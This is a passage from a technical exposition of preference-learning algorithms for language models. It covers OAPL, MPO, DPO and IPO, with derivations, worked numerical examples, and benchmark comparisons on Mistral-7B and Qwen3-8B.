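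Sakhi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a mathematics dataset, with four responses per prompt, and tested it on held-out competition and textbook problems. In the first experiment, the model that generated the responses was 32 updates behind the model being trained. The recommended baseline was stable for $\beta$ of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while OAPL became unstable at small values, where its reward fell and its responses rapidly lost variety. In the second experiment, they increased the delay to 128 and 256 updates. The recommended baseline again reached a higher reward than OAPL, which either lost variety or became erratic.

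These results, reported as curves, support the prediction about OAPL's nominal baseline. They are weaker evidence about OAPL as its developers use it, because the comparison used the same $\beta$ for the baseline and the penalty, not the larger value to which the paper attributes OAPL's stability. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), which introduced OAPL, reports that the method matched or outperformed GRPO on competition mathematics and code generation with significantly fewer samples.

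## Treating the choice between two responses as the action

DPO, IPO and CoPG don't need importance weights because a KL penalty changes the form of the optimal policy. Maximum Preference Optimization (MPO), an algorithm from Jiang and colleagues, keeps the weights but defines the action as choosing which of two given responses to rank first, so the weight on an action can't exceed 2.

### The objective

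As in the choice formulation described earlier, the state is $s=(x,y_1,y_2)$, an action $a$ is an ordering of the two responses, and its reward $r^p(a\mid s)$ is the chance that a judge agrees with it. The model's ranking probabilities $\pi^p_\theta(a\mid s)$, which we can call its local policy, divide each response's probability by the sum of both. If $d$ is the distribution of prompts and pairs in the dataset, the objective is the average reward of the model's rankings:

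$$R(\theta)=\mathbb E_{s\sim d,\;a\sim\pi^p_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[r^p(a\mid s)\big]$$

REINFORCE gives its gradient, since only the local policy depends on $\theta$:

$$\nabla R=\mathbb E_{s\sim d,\;a\sim\pi^p_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[r^p(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi^p_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

As written, this formula is on-policy because it requires orderings sampled from the current model, but the dataset contains labels that judges gave earlier.

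### From one label to two records

Let $I=1$ if the judge preferred $y_1$ and $I=0$ otherwise. Jiang and colleagues turn the label into two records, each with a state, an action and a reward:

| State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| $(x,y_1,y_2)$ | $y_1\succ y_2$ | $I$ |
| $(x,y_1,y_2)$ | $y_2\succ y_1$ | $1-I$ |

Each ordering makes up half of the records for its pair, which gives the behaviour policy of one half mentioned earlier. Importance sampling then moves the average from the current local policy to the records:

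$$\nabla R=\mathbb E_{s\sim d}\left[\sum_a\frac12\cdot\frac{\pi^p_\theta(a\mid s)}{1/2}\,r^p(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi^p_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

The halves cancel, and $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$ as before. The label's average value is the reward, so $I$ and $1-I$ can stand in for the two rewards. The result is Theorem 4.1 of the MPO paper:

$$\nabla R=\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[I\,\nabla\pi^p_\theta(y_1\succ y_2\mid s)+(1-I)\,\nabla\pi^p_\theta(y_2\succ y_1\mid s)\big]$$

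One of the two terms is always zero. Writing the chosen response as $y_w$ and the rejected one as $y_l$ leaves a very short loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}=-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[p_\theta],\qquad p_\theta=\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

This is the preference part of the MPO loss. Jiang and colleagues add terms to it that keep the model near its starting point. The preference part contains no reward model or reference policy, so training needs only one model in memory.

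For the pair in which a judge preferred Misty to Ash, $p_\theta=0.8$ and the importance weights are 1.6 and 0.4, as before. The first record contributes $1.6 \times 1 \times \nabla\log p_\theta$, and the second contributes nothing because its reward is 0. The derivative of $\log p_\theta$ with respect to the log-probability gap between the two responses is $1-p_\theta=0.2$. The gradient with respect to that gap, averaged over the two records, is therefore ½ × 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.16 in the direction that favours Misty.

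### What the importance weights contribute

There is a quicker way to the same theorem. If $r$ is the chance that a judge prefers $y_1$ and $p$ is the model's probability of ranking it first, the expected reward for the pair is

$$p\,r+(1-p)(1-r)$$

Differentiating this directly gives $(2r-1)\nabla p$. Importance sampling estimates a sum from samples, but here the sum has only two terms and the data supplies both. The derivation is correct, though it could omit the importance-sampling step that makes it "off-policy".

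That also explains why the usual variance problem doesn't arise. If training used only one randomly chosen record from the Misty and Ash pair, the estimated reward would be 1.6 half the time and 0 the other half. With both records, it is 0.8 every time. The remaining noise comes from which pairs are in a batch and which judge labelled them.

Adding the same constant to both rewards also leaves the gradient unchanged, because $\nabla p+\nabla(1-p)=0$. In the response-level updates of the previous section, the baseline determined where training on old data would converge. MPO doesn't depend on the baseline in this way because its weights are exact and no action is missing.

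Researchers in machine translation had used almost the same construction years before. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, wanted to train on measures of translation quality that cannot be differentiated. For each source sentence they sampled a set $\mathcal S$ of candidate translations from the model, added the correct translation, and rescaled the model's probabilities within the set:

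$$Q(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'\in\mathcal S}\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)^\alpha}$$

Shen and colleagues then calculated the average error under $Q$ by summing over all the candidates. With two candidates and $\alpha=1$, $Q$ is MPO's local policy. They found that 100 samples worked very well and that using more did not significantly improve results. They introduced the candidate set as an approximation to all possible translations and did not use importance sampling.

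The approximation is biased, as *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) notes, citing Choshen and colleagues. In the cat-name example, suppose Misty has a reward of 0.7 and the other names 0, so that the current policy (0.60 for Misty, 0.15 for Ash and 0.25 for Pepper) earns 0.42 on average. If we draw two responses from that policy, drop any duplicate, and rescale the probabilities within the set, the average reward is 0.50. It is higher because Misty's high probability counts twice, once in getting it into the set and again in the choice within the set.

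Even with pairs freshly sampled from the current policy, MPO's loss doesn't measure the reward of the model's responses, because the local policy reweights responses that already occur with the right frequency.

### The pairs remain uncorrected

The derivation never has to correct for the distribution $d$ because $d$ is part of the objective. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the model is meant to rank responses or write them. According to the proposition by Cao and colleagues in the previous section, an off-policy update without a KL penalty needs importance weights over the whole trajectory, meaning everything the policy did in an episode. In MPO's ranking problem, an episode is a single ordering, and the weight $\pi^p_\theta/\tfrac12$ covers all of it, so MPO meets this requirement. In the problem of writing responses, the trajectory is the text, and the example would require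 weights of 3 for Misty and 0.5 for Ash, which MPO does not include.

The omission does no harm in favourable conditions. Suppose every pair of responses appears in the data, the model can give each response any probability, and majority preferences contain no cycles or ties. Then one policy can rank every pair the way most judges do, and it does so more confidently as training continues. Almost all its probability ends up on the response that beats every other, however often each pair appeared. This resembles DPO's argument that old pairs are enough when a single policy can satisfy all of them.

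The argument fails when preferences are cyclic. In the earlier example, where the majority prefers Misty to Ash, Ash to Pepper and Pepper to Misty, the best average reward comes from going against the majority on the pair that occurs least often.

| Source of pairs | Misty and Ash | Ash and Pepper | Pepper and Misty | Response that MPO converges to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 19% | 48% | 32% | Try Ash |
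| Current policy | 32% | 14% | 54% | Maybe Pepper |

The percentages assume that each pair consists of two independent samples and that pairs of identical responses are discarded. The two rows use the same judges and within-pair weights, but the trained model outputs a different name in each because a different model generated the pairs. A model too limited to fit every pair would have to make the same kind of trade-off even without a cycle in the preferences.

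### How hard each pair pulls

Differentiating $p_\theta$ gives the MPO gradient for one labelled pair:

$$\nabla p_\theta=p_\theta(1-p_\theta)\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

The gradient direction is the one that DPO and IPO use. The logistic loss, $-\log p_\theta$, scales it by $1-p_\theta$ instead of $p_\theta(1-p_\theta)$. These factors are nearly equal when the model ranks the pair correctly with $p_\theta$ near 1. When the model ranks the pair wrongly and $p_\theta$ is near 0, the logistic factor is close to 1 while the other is close to 0.

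| Log-probability of chosen minus rejected | $p_\theta$ | MPO factor | Logistic factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The first row is an ordinary situation. It arises when the chosen response has a log-probability of −125 and the rejected one −120, which are close totals for responses of about a hundred tokens. MPO's gradient on this pair is almost zero, while the logistic loss gives a gradient about 150 times as large.

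MPO's vanishing gradient is accurate, because the expected reward of a policy that almost never picks the better action hardly changes when its parameters move a little. In the derivation, the current model would choose the correct ordering 0.7% of the time, so that ordering's importance weight is only 0.013.

### Responses of unequal length

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so each token lowers it. If the tokens average −1.25, a 100-token response scores −125 and a 96-token response scores −120. Four extra tokens are enough to produce the first row of the table, regardless of the responses' content.

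The MPO factor exceeds 0.1 only if the two responses' total log-probabilities are within about 2.1 of each other. At −1.25 per token, the responses must differ in length by less than two tokens, unless a difference in wording offsets the gap. If the chosen response has 150 tokens and the rejected one 100, $p_\theta$ starts below $10^{-27}$ and the pair has no practical effect. Reversing the lengths puts $p_\theta$ close to 1, where the gradient is just as small. The model therefore learns from MPO's preference loss mainly through pairs whose total log-probabilities happen to be close.

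Dropping the reference also makes the logistic loss sensitive to length. Its gradient is nearly at full strength on pairs whose chosen response is much longer, and close to zero on pairs whose chosen response is much shorter, because the model already gives the shorter response a higher probability. Even if judges had no preference for length, most of the training signal would come from pairs in which the longer response won. This could plausibly teach a model to write longer responses, though Jiang and colleagues don't report response lengths for MPO.

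DPO avoids both problems at the start of training, because every log-ratio margin begins at zero. Shen and colleagues' exponent $\alpha$, which MPO fixes at 1, is a partial remedy because it controls how sharply $Q$ separates the candidates. With $\alpha=0.1$, a gap of −5 shrinks to −0.5, the local probability of the chosen response becomes 0.38, and the gradient factor rises from 0.007 to 0.024.

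### The same flatness protects against wrong labels

When the model confidently ranks a pair against its label, it may not have learned the pair yet, or the judge may have mislabelled it. If the label is wrong, a small gradient is an advantage. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies losses for which $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ is constant, where $z$ is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. One such loss is the sigmoid loss, $\ell(z)=\sigma(-z)=1-\sigma(z)$, which differs from MPO's preference loss only by the constant 1. The paper's proofs about the shape of the sigmoid loss therefore also apply to MPO.

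Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random. The average loss on a pair becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon K$$

where $K$ is the constant sum. With 10% of labels wrong, the gradient shrinks to 80% of its size and keeps its direction, so the best policy stays the same. The logistic loss has no such property. As in the earlier example of labellers who click the wrong response, it fits the model to the distorted preferences in the data.

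Nishimori and colleagues extend the result to errors that favour one side, such as those of an annotator who prefers GPT-4's responses to GPT-3's regardless of quality. Their argument relies on swapping the two responses at random, which equalises the error rates over the dataset as a whole but not for a particular pair. Pairs in which GPT-3's response was better would still have more wrong labels than the others and would count for less in training, which matters if the model can't fit all the pairs.

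They also prove that a policy earns more reward than the reference if its log-ratios rank all responses as the true reward does. Their algorithm, SymPO, applies a symmetric loss to the same log-ratios DPO uses, and in their experiments it improved language models despite noisy labels. The guarantee doesn't hold for MPO's plain log-probabilities. Suppose the reference suggests Misty, the best name, with probability 0.8 and the other two with 0.1 each. A policy with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 still ranks Misty first, but suggests it half as often as the reference does.

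### Matching preferences or maximising them

MPO and the logistic loss also aim for different policies when judges disagree. Suppose 70% of judges prefer the first response. The expected ranking reward is

$$0.7\,p+0.3\,(1-p)=0.3+0.4\,p$$

The expected reward rises steadily with $p$, so maximising it drives $p$ to 1 and the reward to 0.7. The logistic loss, averaged over the labels, pushes $p$ with strength $0.7-p$, which is zero at $p=0.7$. A model with $p=0.7$ ranks the pair the way a randomly chosen judge would, and its expected reward is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

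| $p$ | Average MPO pull | Average logistic pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | −0.20 |

At $p=0.9$ the two losses move the model in opposite directions. Maximising is the right choice if the minority labels are mistakes. It is less obviously right if 30% of users actually want the other answer, though a model that has to give a single answer will please more people by giving the one the majority prefers.

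Jiang and colleagues use both losses. Their weighted loss divides the MPO gradient by $p_\theta$, which turns it into the logistic gradient and removes the flat region where the model is badly wrong. They observe that this loss learns to match the preference probability and is therefore suboptimal when preferences are not deterministic. Their training procedure, Algorithm 1, uses the weighted gradient, and they suggest switching to the plain loss "after training enough iterations", but give no rule for how many are enough. In the example, the first phase would bring $p$ to 0.7 quickly, and the second would push it slowly towards 1.

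The first phase undoes the off-policy correction in the theory behind it. The importance weight of the chosen ordering is $p_\theta/\tfrac12=2p_\theta$, so dividing by $p_\theta$ leaves REINFORCE on recorded orderings without any correction. As in the three-response example in the first section, this update settles where the policy is proportional to the behaviour policy times the reward. The behaviour policy gives each ordering probability one half and the rewards are 0.7 and 0.3, so $p=0.7$.

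Without the weights, the zero point of the reward matters again. If agreement with the judge earned 2 and disagreement 1, instead of 1 and 0, the average rewards would be 1.7 and 1.3 and training would settle at $p=0.57$. The plain MPO loss would still push $p$ towards 1. The weighted phase therefore depends on using rewards of 1 and 0, which make it ordinary maximum-likelihood classification of the labels. Its loss is also the Contrastive Preference Learning loss for complete responses with $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set to 1. Hejna and colleagues had derived that loss from regret, without importance sampling.

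### Results on Mistral-7B

Jiang and colleagues first tested whether MPO could learn preferences without a reference policy. They started from Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. They fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses, then trained it on the pairs for one epoch with each method, using a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷ and batches of 32 pairs. They measured accuracy on 14 benchmarks, one of which, TruthfulQA, has two scores.

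| Benchmark | Fine-tuned model | DPO | IPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, first score | 0.272 | 0.340 | 0.285 | 0.350 |
| TruthfulQA, second score | 0.399 | 0.488 | 0.422 | 0.490 |
| ToxiGen (toxic language) | 0.573 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.656 |
| RTE (textual inference) | 0.661 | 0.718 | 0.693 | 0.737 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.564 | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.620 |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 0.773 | 0.820 | 0.773 | 0.810 |
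| WiC (word meaning in context) | 0.577 | 0.571 | 0.558 | 0.528 |
| Average of all 15 scores | 0.583 | 0.620 | 0.591 | 0.620 |

MPO and DPO are tied on average. Each is higher on seven of the 15 scores, and they tie on the other. The first four rows account for about 60% of MPO's total improvement, and on WiC it lost almost five points. There are no error bars or repeated runs, so differences of a point or two between the methods on single benchmarks mean little.

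The result supports the practical claim that this kind of improvement doesn't require a reference policy, but it is weaker support for the derivation. Jiang and colleagues do not report when, or whether, these runs switched from the weighted loss to the plain one. With plain MPO, pairs of unequal length would have contributed very little in a single epoch, so the weighted loss may well have produced most of the improvement. In that case, the table compares DPO with a logistic loss that lacks a reference, and the importance weights had little effect.

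IPO's small gain is also hard to interpret. The same penalty coefficient restrains a model much more in IPO than in DPO, so a setting that suits DPO could leave a model trained with IPO close to where it started. A fair comparison would tune the coefficient for each method, but Jiang and colleagues report keeping the hyperparameters constant across the preference-learning experiments.

The benchmarks suit a method that learns to rank, because they consist of multiple-choice and classification questions in which the model has to pick the best of several given answers. MPO's objective rewards the same skill. The study doesn't report judged win rates, which would have tested how well the trained models write by having people or a strong model compare the responses they generate.

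## Keeping the model near its reference without fresh samples

MPO's preference loss contains no reference policy, so something else has to stop the model from drifting. The usual choice is a reverse KL penalty, which averages the log-ratio over the current policy's own responses. An offline method doesn't have those responses, and using old ones instead pushes the model away from its reference. In the cat-name example, the reference policy gives Misty, Ash and Pepper probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the current policy gives them 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25. The average log-ratio is 0.40 over the current policy's responses, which is the true penalty, but −0.36 over the reference's. Minimising the second average would make the reference's responses less and less probable, because that average has no lower limit.

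DPO and IPO use the KL penalty only in their derivations, so how close the model stays to its reference depends on how much the preference pairs constrain it.

### Pairs do not fix absolute probabilities

Jiang and colleagues point out that multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same number $M$ leaves the log-ratio margin unchanged:

$$\log\frac{M\,\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{M\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}=m_\theta$$

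The DPO and IPO losses both depend on the policy only through this margin. The policies in the table all make Misty four times as probable as Ash, so each loss is the same for all of them on that pair, however many labels are collected. The last column uses the earlier reward of 0.693 for Misty and $\beta=0.5$.

| Misty | Ash | Pepper | KL divergence from reference | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
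| 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.22 | 0.235 |
| 0.364 | 0.091 | 0.545 | 0.09 | 0.205 |
| 0.060 | 0.015 | 0.925 | 0.29 | −0.103 |
| 0.796 | 0.199 | 0.005 | 1.07 | 0.014 |

The first row is the best policy. In a real language model, "Pepper" stands for everything else the model could write, including nonsense.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the KL regularisation fails in both DPO and IPO, because it would need comparisons that link every possible response, and no real dataset has them.

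This describes which policies minimise the loss, but training may not reach the bad ones, because it starts at the reference and follows a particular path. If the policy has one adjustable score per response, labels on Misty and Ash raise one score and lower the other by the same amount, and Pepper's score doesn't change. Training then ends at the policy in the second row, which is closer to the reference than the best policy is. A neural network shares parameters between responses, so it could end up at a different policy, and the loss on the pairs would not show this.

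### Unanimous labels remove the limit on the margin

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identified a different problem, which arises when preferences are deterministic. If every judge prefers Misty to Ash, the Bradley-Terry model can fit this preference only with an infinite reward gap, so DPO keeps increasing the margin. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that the best policy then gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$.

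The coefficient $\beta$ still affects how large the margin must be for a given level of confidence. Predicting the preference with 99% probability requires a margin of 0.9 at $\beta=5$, 9.2 at $\beta=0.5$ and 46 at $\beta=0.1$. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts $\beta$ separately for each pair, but no positive value gives a unanimous pair a finite best margin.

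The standard pipeline has some protection against drifting from the reference because it fits a reward model first. If that model assigns a gap of 3 between two responses, the best margin at $\beta=0.5$ is $3/0.5=6$. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts the argument that removing the learned reward removes an important source of regularisation.

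Researchers disagree about how often the problem occurs. Jiang and colleagues write that most preferences are deterministic in practice, whereas Tang, Guo and colleagues write in *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) that they almost never are. Both can be right, because a dataset with one label per pair looks unanimous even if a third of judges would have disagreed. When each pair has only one label, only similar pairs with opposite labels can limit the margin, because they affect the same parameters.

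IPO sets a finite target for the margin. *Generalized Preference Optimization* repeats a small test by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues with three actions and a uniform reference. The first action beats the other two, and the second beats the third. At $\beta=1$, the policy trained with the logistic loss converged to always choosing the first action, but the one trained with IPO's squared loss did not. No policy can meet a target margin of 1 for all three pairs, because the first and third actions would have to be both 1 and 2 apart. The squared loss is smallest when the margin is 2/3 between neighbouring actions and 4/3 between the first and third, which gives probabilities of 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15.

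*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* shows that IPO reduces to linear regression when the policy's log-probabilities are linear in a set of features. Doubling the penalty coefficient halves every fitted parameter, so the coefficient still limits how far the policy moves from the reference even when the labels are unanimous. But IPO sets a finite target only for the margin between the two responses, so its loss doesn't change if both their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor.

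### A hidden penalty that depends on whose samples it uses

*Generalized Preference Optimization* explains how these losses restrain the policy at all. Write the loss on a pair as $f(\beta m_\theta)$, where $f$ is logistic for DPO and squared for IPO. Near the reference the margin is small, and a Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathbb E\big[f(\beta m_\theta)\big]\approx f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb E[m_\theta]+\tfrac12 f''(0)\,\beta^2\,\mathbb E[m_\theta^2]$$

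For DPO, the loss on one pair with margin $m_\theta$ is roughly $0.693-\frac12\beta m_\theta+\frac18\beta^2m_\theta^2$. The linear term favours the chosen response. The squared term pulls the margin back towards zero, so it acts as an implicit penalty for leaving the reference.

The ratio $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$ measures the strength of this penalty. It is ½ for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss $(\beta m_\theta-1)^2$, so DPO should need a larger $\beta$ than IPO to restrain the policy equally. In a summarisation experiment with a large preference model as the judge, the squared loss did best at a $\beta$ of about 1 and most other losses at about 10. The expansion can't fully explain this, because an exponential loss, $e^{-\beta m_\theta}$, has the same ratio as the squared loss but restrained the policy about as weakly as the logistic loss did. The shape of the loss far from zero seems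 to matter more. As $\beta m_\theta$ grows, the squared loss eventually rises again, while the logistic and exponential losses keep falling.

How well does the hidden penalty imitate the KL penalty? Let $h(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, and suppose both responses in a pair are independent samples from $\mu$. Multiplying out the square gives

$$\mathbb E_\mu\big[\nabla\tfrac12m_\theta^2\big]=2\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[h\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]-2\,\mathbb E_\mu[h]\;\mathbb E_\mu\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]$$

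If $\mu$ is the current policy, $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero, so the second term vanishes and the first is twice the gradient of the reverse KL divergence. So on fresh samples, the hidden penalty and the KL penalty push the policy in the same direction.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, work out what happens when the pairs come from the reference policy instead. The average of $h$ is then a negative forward KL divergence, and the gradient becomes

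$$2\,\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}\big[h\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]+2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\;\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]$$

Training moves against this gradient, so the second term lowers the probability of both chosen and rejected responses, and does so more strongly as the policy moves away from the reference. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the hidden penalty shifts probability towards responses outside the reference's distribution. That doesn't follow from the second term alone, because the first term raises the probability of any response that has become less probable than under the reference. If each response has its own score, the two terms together leave the sum of the scores unchanged.

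There is still a mismatch with the KL penalty, which Nguyen and colleagues illustrate with four actions. The reference gives these actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and their rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. They compare the two gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity falls quickly as $\beta$ shrinks. With one score per action and the policy at its optimum, it is 0.91 at $\beta=1$ and −0.05 at $\beta=0.05$.

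At $\beta=0.05$, the best policy almost always takes the second action, and the first action's probability has dropped from 50% to 0.02%. The KL penalty would raise that probability again, but the hidden penalty lowers it further. This is because the hidden penalty compares each log-ratio with the average over the reference's samples, and the first action's log-ratio of −7.7 is above the average of −10.7. Multiplying each pair by both responses' importance weights makes the hidden penalty match the KL penalty again in theory, and Nguyen and colleagues build a weighted version of DPO on this result.

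*Generalized Preference Optimization* gives a counterexample in which the reference is a distribution with three peaks and the policy is the same distribution shifted sideways by an adjustable amount. When the data come from a distribution with three different, narrow peaks, the squared term has several minima, some far from zero shift. Gradient descent could stop at one of these and leave the KL divergence high. The paper calls its settings fairly ad hoc, but the example shows that sharing a global minimum with the KL divergence isn't enough to ensure that minimising the squared term keeps the policy near the reference.

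The paper also tracked the squared term and the KL divergence while training a 700-million-parameter model to summarise. They moved together when $\beta$ was large and the policy stayed near the reference, but the relationship weakened when $\beta$ was small. Where they moved together, the squared term ranged from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 30. The paper describes the KL divergence as varying far more, which is true in absolute terms, but both ranges span a factor of 100. A hidden penalty of this kind can therefore restrain the policy near the reference, where training starts, but becomes less reliable as the policy moves away.

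### Adding the likelihood of supervised data

Jiang and colleagues add an explicit restraint that needs only stored text. The full MPO loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{MPO}}=\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}-\beta\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal D_{\text{ref}}$ is the supervised data used to train the reference policy, $\mathcal D_{\text{pre}}$ is pretraining text, and $\gamma$ is the weight on the pretraining term. The pretraining term comes from earlier work with PPO, where developers added it to stop performance on public language benchmarks from declining.

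The supervised term is a forward KL penalty in disguise. By definition,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}]-\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[\log\pi_\theta]$$

The first part doesn't depend on $\theta$, so minimising the divergence means maximising the likelihood of the reference's responses. $\mathcal D_{\text{ref}}$ contains the reference's training examples, not its own samples, so maximising their likelihood approximates this objective only as well as the reference imitates those examples.

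Forward and reverse KL penalise different failures. Suppose a policy copies the reference 99% of the time, but otherwise writes a text that has a one-in-a-trillion probability under the reference. Its reverse KL is 0.22, but its forward KL is only 0.01. Now suppose a policy almost stops suggesting Pepper, giving it a probability of 0.01 and the other two options 0.495 each. Its reverse KL is 0.86 and its forward KL is 2.09. A forward penalty is therefore good at stopping a model from forgetting what the reference could do, but it does little to prevent occasional outputs that the reference would almost never produce.

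The supervised term fixes both problems with pairs in the cat example. Suppose all judges prefer Misty to Ash, the supervised answers have the same proportions as the reference's, and $\beta=0.5$. MPO's best policy gives Misty 0.364, Ash 0.036 and Pepper 0.6. Ash keeps some probability despite the unanimous labels, and the pair's combined share is now fixed at the reference's 0.4. The drawback is that Misty can gain probability only from Ash, whereas the reward-based objective also moved probability from Pepper to Misty. And if the supervised data didn't include Ash, nothing would keep its probability above zero.

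To test the regulariser, Jiang and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on tasks unrelated to the preference data, training one model on HellaSwag and another on MetaMathQA, a mathematics dataset. They then trained both models on the HH-RLHF preference pairs and measured how much of its earlier skill each retained.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuned model | DPO | IPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.841 | 0.801 | 0.817 | 0.861 |
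| GSM8K | 0.648 | 0.589 | 0.585 | 0.671 |
| MATH | 0.170 | 0.129 | 0.122 | 0.160 |

DPO and IPO lost accuracy on all three, while MPO gained on two and lost a little on MATH. On TruthfulQA, which is closer to the preference data, MPO improved on the fine-tuned models but scored slightly below DPO each time.

MPO kept training on the supervised data during the preference stage, while DPO and IPO did not, so this rehearsal may explain the result. A penalty for moving away from the reference could at best preserve the reference's scores, so the gains on HellaSwag and GSM8K look more like an effect of the extra training. Adding the same supervised term to DPO would have separated the two explanations. Jiang and colleagues concede that retraining on the reference data will cause overfitting to it, and they did not test different regularisation weights. MPO also requires the supervised data, which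 developers who start from someone else's model may not have.

### Why a supervised term acts as pessimism

A second justification for likelihood terms is that rewards can be unreliable. Offline reinforcement learning has long relied on pessimism, which means assuming the worst about actions the data barely covers. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* that a supervised loss does this implicitly. Cao and colleagues extend the argument to policy gradients on old responses.

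They start from the unweighted update that subtracts the mean penalised return $\bar R$ of the old responses. Asymmetric REINFORCE, which Arnal and colleagues proposed in 2025, lowers the baseline by a constant $\delta$, on the grounds that another policy's failures are not particularly worth learning from. Arnal and colleagues mainly studied rewards without a KL penalty. Cao and colleagues apply the shift to the penalised return $R_\pi$ and split the update in two:

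$$\mathbb E_\mu\big[(R_\pi-\bar R+\delta)\nabla\log\pi\big]=\mathbb E_\mu\big[(R_\pi-\bar R)\nabla\log\pi\big]+\delta\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[\nabla\log\pi\big]$$

The last term, which would average to zero on fresh samples, is supervised fine-tuning on the old responses and pulls the policy towards the behaviour policy.

To connect this with pessimism, Cao and colleagues describe a game against an adversary who chooses the reward function. The adversary tries to make the policy look bad compared with the behaviour policy, but pays a cost for disagreeing with the rewards in the data. The cost is $\eta$ times the variance of the disagreement. If nothing else restricts the reward function, we can solve the adversary's problem by hand. With $\delta=1/(2\eta)$, the best move is to deduct

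$$\delta\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}-1\right)$$

from the reward of each response. A response that the policy writes three times as often as the behaviour policy did loses $2\delta$, and one that it writes equally often loses nothing. The data contains relatively few examples of the first kind, so its reward is the easiest to dispute.

After the adversary pays the cost, the policy is worse off by $\frac\delta2\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\mathbb E_\mu\big[(\frac{\pi}{\mu}-1)^2\big]$, measures how far two distributions differ. The best policy against this adversary satisfies

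$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\delta\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The shifted update is zero at this policy, which has the same form as the pessimistic target that Sakhi and colleagues derived for a lowered baseline. In the cat example with the older model's responses and $\delta=0.5$, it gives Misty 0.32, Ash 0.20 and Pepper 0.47, compared with 0.50, 0.125 and 0.375 without the shift.

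Pessimism reduces how much the data has to cover. With the unshifted baseline, Cao and colleagues' guarantee requires data that covers every policy in the class. With the shift, the trained policy does almost as well as any policy that the data covers, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ prompts. The required shift shrinks at the same rate, so it pulls the policy towards the old responses less as data accumulates. The proof assumes that the class contains a weighted geometric average of any two of its policies, and there is no obvious reason why this would hold for a neural network of fixed size.

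The argument concerns likelihood on responses whose rewards are known. MPO's supervised examples have no preference labels, so its term is pessimistic in this sense only if those examples resemble the responses that judges compared.

### A stronger penalty inside DPO

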